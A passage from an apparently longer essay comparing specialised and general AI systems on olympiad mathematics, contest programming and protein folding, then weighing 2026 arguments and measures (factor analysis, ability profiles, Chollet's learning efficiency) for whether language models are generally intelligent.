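Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems. One of them, AlphaProof, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A language model suggests steps and a search program tries them out, using the method by which an earlier system, AlphaZero, learned chess. AlphaProof then trains on each proof that passes the check. To provide enough practice, another model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof also continued training during the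 contest, using variations of the problem it was trying to solve.

AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. A program derives everything that follows from the known facts about a diagram, and a language model suggests points or lines to add to the diagram. On the 2024 geometry problem, the model suggested a point that formed a right angle with two existing ones. The new point created pairs of similar triangles, which the program used to complete the proof. The solution took 19 seconds.

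In 2025 Google entered a general language model in the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The Deep Think setting lets the model explore several solutions at once and combine them before it answers.

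| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Search for formal proofs | Reasoning in ordinary language |
| Human help | Experts translated the problems by hand | Selected example solutions, and general hints in the instructions |
| Time | 19 seconds to three days per problem | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Score | 28 out of 42 (silver) | 35 out of 42 (gold) |

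In 2025, a model from OpenAI solved the same five problems as Google's model and received the same score (Willison, 2025). Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that OpenAI's team preferred general reasoning methods to specialised mathematical tools.

The scores differ by one problem, and the two years had different problems, so they are weak evidence of which method is better at mathematics. The difference in human help matters more. In 2024 experts had to translate each question into formal language before the machines could start, whereas Gemini needed no translation. Gemini's proofs were also readable enough for the Olympiad's own coordinators to mark, though the coordinators did not check how the system had produced them.

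Both entries mixed general and specialised training. AlphaProof contained a language model that had learned from other material before it specialised, and Google had given its Gemini model extra training on mathematical problems and proofs. The 2025 result therefore shows that a general model with extra mathematical training can match or beat a specialised system with a general component.

AlphaGeometry 2 came closest to being truly narrow. Google trained the system's language model from scratch on artificial geometry data. The system could solve only geometry problems, including 83% of those set at the Olympiad in the previous 25 years. This is good evidence that Olympiad geometry doesn't require general intelligence once a problem is in formal language, though people still had to read the problems and translate them.

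General models have a clearer advantage in the range of tasks they can do. *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reports that, two months after the Olympiad, an advanced version of Deep Think reached gold-medal level in a programming contest for university teams and solved one problem that no team had solved. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 were not built for such a contest.

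### Programming contests

OpenAI had already compared hand-built and learned methods in programming. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, school students write programs to solve six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants can earn partial credit by solving a problem's subtasks, and they may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

For the 2024 contest OpenAI took its general reasoning model o1, trained it further on programming and added a strategy that engineers had designed for this event. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) explains how the result, called o1-ioi, worked:

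1. The model wrote thousands of candidate programs, working on each subtask separately.
2. It also wrote test inputs, and the software grouped together programs that gave the same output on all of them.
3. The software ranked the groups, using test results and a learned estimate of quality.
4. It submitted the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtask.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer model, without such a strategy. Out of 1,024 programs, the software submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. A gold medal required about 360 points.

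| System | Submissions per problem | How the software chose them | Score (out of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-built strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | Most computation | 396 |

The third row shows that o1-ioi could already write programs good enough for a gold medal, but neither the model nor the strategy could reliably pick them out. o3 was better at checking its own work. For some problems it wrote a second program, slow but simple enough to trust, and compared the two programs' answers on small cases. o3 learned this check through reinforcement learning, without anyone designing it, and the check did part of what OpenAI's engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi.

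This comparison of specialised and general methods is imperfect because OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, used a version with more recent training data, and had trained it with far more computing power than o1. Specialising had clearly helped the model OpenAI had at the time, but that model's successor still did better. On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, o1 did better than 89% of competitors, o1-ioi did better than 93% without its hand-built strategy and 98% with it, and o3 did better than 99.8%.

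Researchers have since built specialised systems again, this time with better models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) generated many programs with the language model gpt-oss-120b, then grouped and ranked them much as OpenAI had done. This was enough for gold at the 2025 contest. On a single attempt, the model earned only about 41% of the marks, while gold required 73%.

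The same team at the chip company NVIDIA entered a system unofficially in the 2026 contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained a large language model on solutions and reasoning from a stronger model, GLM-5.2. During the contest, the system wrote 200 programs for a problem, submitted ten that differed as much as possible, and used their scores to write the next batch. In the fifth and last round, it wrote 1,000 programs. The system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best student scored 498.3. The system kept to the students' time and submission limits, but it ran on up to 760 powerful processors and the organisers didn't supervise it.

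The result doesn't establish that a specialised model is now better at programming than a general one, because Ficek and colleagues report no 2026 score for a general model. On the 2025 problems, GLM-5.2 earned 66.0% of the marks on a single attempt, and the model that had learned from it earned 59.4%. The contest result depended heavily on repeated attempts with feedback, a method that could also be used with a general model. The changes made for the 2026 contest probably added little, because the system averaged 521.7 points in five later runs without them, with scores from 495 to 546.

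### Where a specialised system probably still leads

Predicting the shape of proteins is a better candidate for a task on which a specialised system still leads. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does in the body. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the position of each atom from the sequence of amino acids.

AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured. It also compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. The network's design suits this problem because it tracks how each pair of positions is related and produces coordinates rather than text.

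AlphaFold's task requires no knowledge of anything except proteins. Ordinary text contains little of the relevant data, so a language model trained on every biology textbook still lacks most of what AlphaFold learned. Specialised systems are therefore likely to keep their lead here, although this is an inference from the nature of the task and not the result of a contest in 2026. Weather forecasting is similar, because decades of measurements provide exact training data that rarely appears in text.

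A general model can overcome the disadvantage by running AlphaFold, as a biologist would. It still has to recognise that the question depends on a protein's shape, supply the right sequence and judge whether the answer makes sense. Having a general system choose which narrow system to use is one way round Fodor's problem of assigning work to modules. People use calculators and chess programs in the same way.

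### Whether generality helps or is necessary

General models may do well at a task because general training helps, even if the task doesn't require general intelligence. Training on ordinary text teaches a model to read the question, and a method learned in one subject may be useful in another. A company can also sell a general model to millions of customers, so it can afford far more computing power and engineers than a team that builds a system only for geometry. The general model might then perform better only because its makers spent more on it.

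A fair test would compare two systems with the same computing power and the same training in mathematics, only one of which had also been trained on a wide range of other subjects. None of the contests made this comparison. Google did not publish how much computing power it used for its 2025 Olympiad result, and OpenAI's two systems differed in both computing power and training data.

Even if the general system clearly won such a test, the result would show only that breadth is an advantage. Showing that a task requires general intelligence in practice would also take evidence that well-funded narrow systems keep failing at it. But narrow or nearly narrow systems have succeeded at chess, translation between well-documented languages and driving in prepared cities. The evidence is less direct for most Olympiad mathematics and contest programming, because the specialised systems began with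 language models that had some general training.

A model can have general training and still fall far short of general intelligence. Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, the smaller of the two models that Ficek and colleagues trained, has 30 billion adjustable values and uses only 3 billion at a time. Before its specialised training in programming, it scored 130 out of 600 on the 2025 problems in a single attempt. Afterwards it scored 291, more than an untuned model in the same family with about eighteen times as many adjustable values. With five rounds of feedback it reached 468, about 30 points above the gold-medal line. General training had enabled it to read a problem and write code, but its initial score of 130 makes it a poor candidate for general intelligence. Most of the improvement came from the programming training and repeated attempts.

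## Whether current language models are generally intelligent

The strongest models of 2026 are better candidates for general intelligence, since they write proofs, translate, program and learn unfamiliar games. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026) that language models are already generally intelligent.

### The case in *Nature*

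Chen and colleagues work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. They start from a common definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. It must cover many fields and do well in each. According to an article for the university by Erika Johnson, they don't require the system to be free of mistakes, master every subject, think as people do or surpass people. No individual is perfect or masters everything, so demanding this of a machine would hold it to a higher standard than we apply to each other.

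They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a Turing test checks. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be a requirement for general intelligence because very few people reach it.

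The step from this evidence to general intelligence is what philosophers call an inference to the best explanation. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the essay's argument that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without ever looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence adds up. Chen and his co-authors think we should judge machines the same way, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

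Most of the essay answers objections, including the objection that language models have no model of the world. It argues that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, such as whether a glass would survive a fall onto a pillow instead of concrete. This is close to the definition in the theorem about agents with many goals. But the taxi networks show that a system can answer ordinary questions well and still have a poor map, so a few correct predictions don't establish how good a model's picture of the world is.

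Another objection is that intelligence needs a body. The essay replies that people would call an alien intelligent even if they communicated with it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's disability did not make him less intelligent. Some also object that models don't set their own goals. The essay replies that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers only when asked, would still be intelligent.

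Philosophers who commented on Daily Nous thought these two answers needed more argument. Daniel Story pointed out that the essay defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the motor control requirement as biased towards humans. Will Conner argued that the usual reason for requiring a body is that a generally intelligent system must adapt to feedback from its surroundings, which Hawking did all his life. Conner also suggested that such a system must form new goals when a situation requires them.

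These objections matter for the claim about open-ended environments. An oracle that never acts could pass every exam in the second tier without showing that it could run a kitchen or get home from a strange town. The essay's evidence is mostly about language and problem solving, so it supports generality across questions better than across situations. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which many people use for something more demanding, such as a machine that could replace most workers.

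### Whether people and models are comparable

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, and no rival explanation of that behaviour leaves out intelligence. Engineers built language models, however, and know that they work by statistical prediction of tokens. Vannacci argues that this mechanism already suffices to explain what the models do, so establishing general intelligence would require finding behaviour that the mechanism can't fully account for.

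The difference between the two cases is real, but the condition is too strong. A computer's mechanism accounts for everything it does, so no computer could ever meet the condition, although Vannacci says that artificial general intelligence isn't impossible in principle. The proposed explanation, "It predicts tokens", is also too general. It is as true of GPT-2 as of GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't explain why Astra can learn an unfamiliar game and GPT-2 can't. Natural selection similarly explains why people have brains that helped their ancestors survive, but that doesn't show that those brains aren't intelligent. A more detailed account of how a model works might reveal general methods of reasoning or thousands of special tricks. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, admits in Johnson's article that nobody has such an account yet.

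Tim Maudlin's objection on Daily Nous is harder to answer. He begins with a look-up table like Block's, which shows that good answers alone don't prove intelligence. He argues that an inference to the best explanation should use everything we know, including where the answers came from. A glance is normally enough to recognise fruit in a shop, but not if you know that people have spent years making imitation fruit and may have put some on the shelves. Likewise, we know that engineers built language models and trained them on human writing, so humanlike answers are weaker evidence of intelligence from a model than from a person. Maudlin would be more willing to consider a silicon-based alien intelligent if it had evolved.

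Maudlin uses "intelligence" for something like the process that goes on in people. If general intelligence is an ability rather than a process, a machine that had the ability would be generally intelligent, however it worked. His point about evidence still applies, because nobody can test a machine on every task. Someone who wins a medal in mathematics can almost certainly follow a recipe and remember what you told them yesterday. We can assume this because such abilities go together in people, but we would need to know that they also go together in models before assuming the same of a model.

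### A common factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general factor, which he called *g*, influences all the scores. Factor analysis is the statistical method for finding such factors from correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

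Suppose a vocabulary test correlates 0.72 with an arithmetic test and 0.54 with a memory test, and the arithmetic and memory tests correlate 0.48 with each other. If the tests share only one factor, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.6 for memory fit exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. The average share here is (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.36)/3, or about 60%.

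Loadings that fit a single factor can usually be found for three tests, so a fourth is needed to check whether one factor is enough. If the fourth is a drawing test that correlates at 0.45 with vocabulary, its loading should be 0.5 and its correlation with arithmetic should be 0.40. If its correlation with arithmetic were 0.10 instead, one factor wouldn't be enough.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied this method to language models, treating each one as a test-taker. They took public scores for 3,862 models and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered school mathematics, common sense, reading, and subjects such as law and medicine. All the correlations between tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with an average of 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the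 differences between models, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

By this measure, ability is more general in models than in people. But a common factor only describes how scores vary together, and the scores themselves can be low. The models averaged only 18% on one of the 12 tests, a set of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. Ilić and Gignac point out that psychologists find *g* at every level of human ability, so a population of weak models can have it too. They also avoid calling their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because none of the tests involved spatial reasoning.

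One of their tests was WinoGrande, the large collection of pronoun problems. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.91 with a combined test of law, ethics and philosophy, but only 0.47 with one set of elementary mathematics problems. So a model's success with pronouns was much better evidence that it knew a lot than that it could solve elementary mathematics problems.

Later studies used harder tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests of different kinds and 0.79 between tests of the same kind. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first sum captured about half of the differences. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. It was higher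 for models that were good at operating computers but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Several of Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it and GPT-5 lowest, hence the name "Claudiness".

The common factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared models from different periods on the same four tests. The first component accounted for 92% of the differences among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. The drop is consistent with models becoming more specialised, but the first group had eight models and the second only four. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the differences even if the scores were random. According to the *ADELE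 technical blog*, other studies have found from one to three factors, mostly because researchers sampled different models and used tests that cover too little.

### Why the scores go together

A common factor doesn't have to come from a common ability. In a primary school, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, newer language models are usually better at everything, and Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's size, measured by its number of parameters. Krakauer adds that the factor could also arise because developers train their models on much the same internet text and know which tests other people will use to judge the results.

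Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce almost the same correlations between performance on different tasks. The Claude models are slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics.

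In the deep world, a model's high scores on forty tests are good evidence that it will do well on a forty-first, but in the contingent world this holds only if the developer has also prepared the model for that test. Outsiders rarely know whether the developer has. Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that every model lacks, because if they all score zero on a test, there are no differences in their scores to correlate with other results.

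### A profile of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) looks for such missing abilities directly. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, so a score of 100 would mean AGI. The division is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of factor analyses, and the tests are adapted from those that psychologists give to people.

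| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
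| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotate a shape in the mind | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to an image | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. It lost what it had learned in a conversation once the conversation ended. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers hide this weakness with "capability contortions", which use a model's strengths to make up for a missing ability. For example, software can paste a record of yesterday's conversation into today's input so that the model seems to remember it. The researchers expect this to fail on work that takes days or weeks, because the record becomes too long and takes too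 much computation to process.

Not everyone would count the workaround as a failure. In the Google DeepMind proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including any tools built into it. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games shows how much can depend on this choice.

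GPT-5's total of 57 suggests that it was more than halfway to AGI, but that figure depends on how the points are combined. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weights, excellent speed can make up for having no lasting memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore varies how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At one setting, the measure is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead, and say that a system with 90 points but no memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

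Hendrycks and colleagues have not published an update for the models of 2026. Their project page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which finds that language models don't meet this definition, also relies on the 2025 results. Some of those results must be out of date. GPT-5 scored nothing for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback, and Astra did something very close to this in the hidden games. But adaptation is worth only one point in a hundred, compared with ten for memory storage, so full marks for it would have raised GPT-5's total from 57 to 58.

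Burnell and colleagues propose a fuller test of ten partly distinct abilities, including attention, learning, judging one's own knowledge, and social understanding. For each ability, they would report the percentage of people a system outperforms in a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. So far they have published profiles only for imaginary systems, because there are almost no good tests for several of the abilities, including learning and social understanding.

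### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet of the ARC Prize Foundation rejects both kinds of measurement. As Krakauer summarises the argument, test scores measure skill, and a developer can produce skill with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. A system is more efficient the more skill it reaches and the more the new task differs from anything it has met before, and less efficient the more prior knowledge and practice it needed.

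Comparisons of learning efficiency depend on what counts as prior knowledge, which is particularly hard to decide for language models. Suppose two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000. If neither knew anything useful beforehand, the first learned a thousand times as efficiently. If each began with knowledge worth 100 games of practice, the totals are 110 and 10,100, so the first was only about 92 times as efficient.

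In ARC-AGI-3, only the moves made during a game count as practice, and by that standard Astra is at least as efficient as people. But before playing, it had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and perhaps many similar games. If all of that counts as practice, it learns much less efficiently than a child. People also bring years of experience and what evolution built into their brains to a new game. A strict comparison would have to count those too, and nobody knows how to measure evolution and a training set in the same units.

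The *Nature* essay, as quoted on Daily Nous, dismisses the question of how fast a system learns by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is right about chess, but it misses Chollet's point, because someone who needs ten years to learn anything will be useless in a job that changes every year. Speed of learning matters less for a model that has already practised nearly everything its users want, although nobody can prepare it for tasks that don't exist yet.

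The essay also appeared a month before ARC-AGI-3, and the models that Chen and colleagues called generally intelligent failed that test almost completely. Astra's later success makes the essay's conclusion easier to defend now than it was then, but the earlier failures show that olympiad medals were poor evidence that a model could learn a simple game.

### Uneven ability in models and people

Researchers often call the abilities of language models "jagged", because a model can solve problems that most people can't and fail at others that most people find easy. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, account for this unevenness in their measure of generality by comparing how often models succeed at each level of difficulty. A model that fails only at the hardest tasks counts as more general than one with the same average score whose failures are scattered among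 easy and hard tasks. The measure doesn't assume that intelligence underlies the scores.

The average depends on which tasks are included. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of office tasks and 5% of household tasks. If nine tenths of the tasks are office tasks, it averages 86%, and if half are, it averages 50%. How uneven the model's abilities look depends on how we rank tasks, and we usually rank them by how hard people find them. If we ranked them by how hard they are for computers, multiplying ten-digit numbers would rank as easy and folding a shirt as hard, and people's abilities would look uneven too.

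Even so, the gaps between a model's abilities are larger than those between a healthy person's. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, which is about normal for human tests, someone who does better than 98% of people at one will typically do better than about 84% at the other. Healthy adults who excel at mathematics can also remember a conversation from the day before. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that psychologists see only in people with brain damage. David Duffy, a Daily Nous reader, compares models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and adds that people with such a disorder can still be generally intelligent. That seems right about the patients, but we don't expect them to do a job that depends on remembering what happened last week.

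A demanding profile can also exclude most healthy people. If scores on ten abilities followed a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 means mastery of everything they test, not just a college degree. A machine could therefore fall short of their standard and still have a broader range than the average adult. Another philosopher on Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran, questions the essay's assumption that people have general intelligence. Turing showed that one machine can carry out any computation, and it isn't obvious that anything similar is true of human thought.

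Human gaps are also easier to foresee. We expect a lawyer to know little chemistry, and the lawyer is usually aware of this too. Another commenter on Daily Nous notes that a professor can often say which parts of an answer might be wrong. The *Nature* essay answers complaints about invented facts by saying that people have false memories, but Elisa Freschi objects in the Daily Nous discussion that these are different kinds of mistakes. When work is delegated, a supervisor who can't predict where the mistakes will be has to check everything.

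More recent models are also uneven when they carry out research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two projects are a very small sample, the original authors may have preferred their own approach, and people's research is often rejected too. But a competent researcher needs to do sound research as well as engineering, and the agents' success with the engineering was a poor guide to whether specialists would accept their research.

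### How the answer depends on the definition

| Definition of general intelligence | Do current models meet it? |
|---|---|
| Ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do (Chen and colleagues) | Arguably, if physical skill and acting without a request don't count |
| A common factor in test scores (Ilić and Gignac) | Yes, but so did the much weaker models of earlier years |
| The abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | GPT-5 did not, and there are no published scores for the models of 2026 |
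| Efficiency at learning new skills (Chollet) | Yes for one set of games, if earlier training doesn't count as practice |

Another definition compares machines with people skilled at each task. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that Google DeepMind's scale of levels requires a "competent" AGI to match the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The scale's 2025 update placed the models of the time one level lower, at "emerging". The average person would not meet this standard, since hardly anyone is a skilled accountant, programmer and translator at once, but it is close to what an employer would want from a machine.

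By the standard of a competent person, used in the definition at the start, the best models come close to general intelligence on short tasks that have a clear goal and are presented as text or images. The evidence is much weaker for work that lasts weeks, where a person would remember what happened, notice what had changed and judge whether the result was worth having. Since most jobs consist largely of such work, it is too early to call the models generally intelligent without qualification. Calling them narrow would be less accurate, because no narrow system has covered such a range of tasks.

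Some definitions of general intelligence make the AI-complete claim true without any test of a machine. If adequate conversation is enough for general intelligence, as it would be for someone who used only the essay's first tier, then any machine that converses as well as people is generally intelligent. Chollet's definition also makes the claim true for open-ended environments, if "open-ended" means that the environment keeps requiring new skills. A machine that learned those skills as readily as people do would have the ability that Chollet calls intelligence.

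The ability profiles define general intelligence as requiring social ability. Burnell and colleagues include social understanding among their ten abilities, so on their account a machine without it isn't fully general. The AI-complete claim is the converse, that social ability requires general intelligence. People can easily confuse the two claims, but the first doesn't imply the second.

The claim that a task requires general intelligence is informative only if the task and general intelligence are defined independently. Typed conversation meets this condition when general intelligence is defined, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, by the profile of a well-educated adult. A machine that could only read and write might converse by text as well as anyone, but it would score at most 80 out of 100 on their scale, which gives 20 points for vision and hearing. On this definition, the logical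 version of the claim is false for typed conversation.
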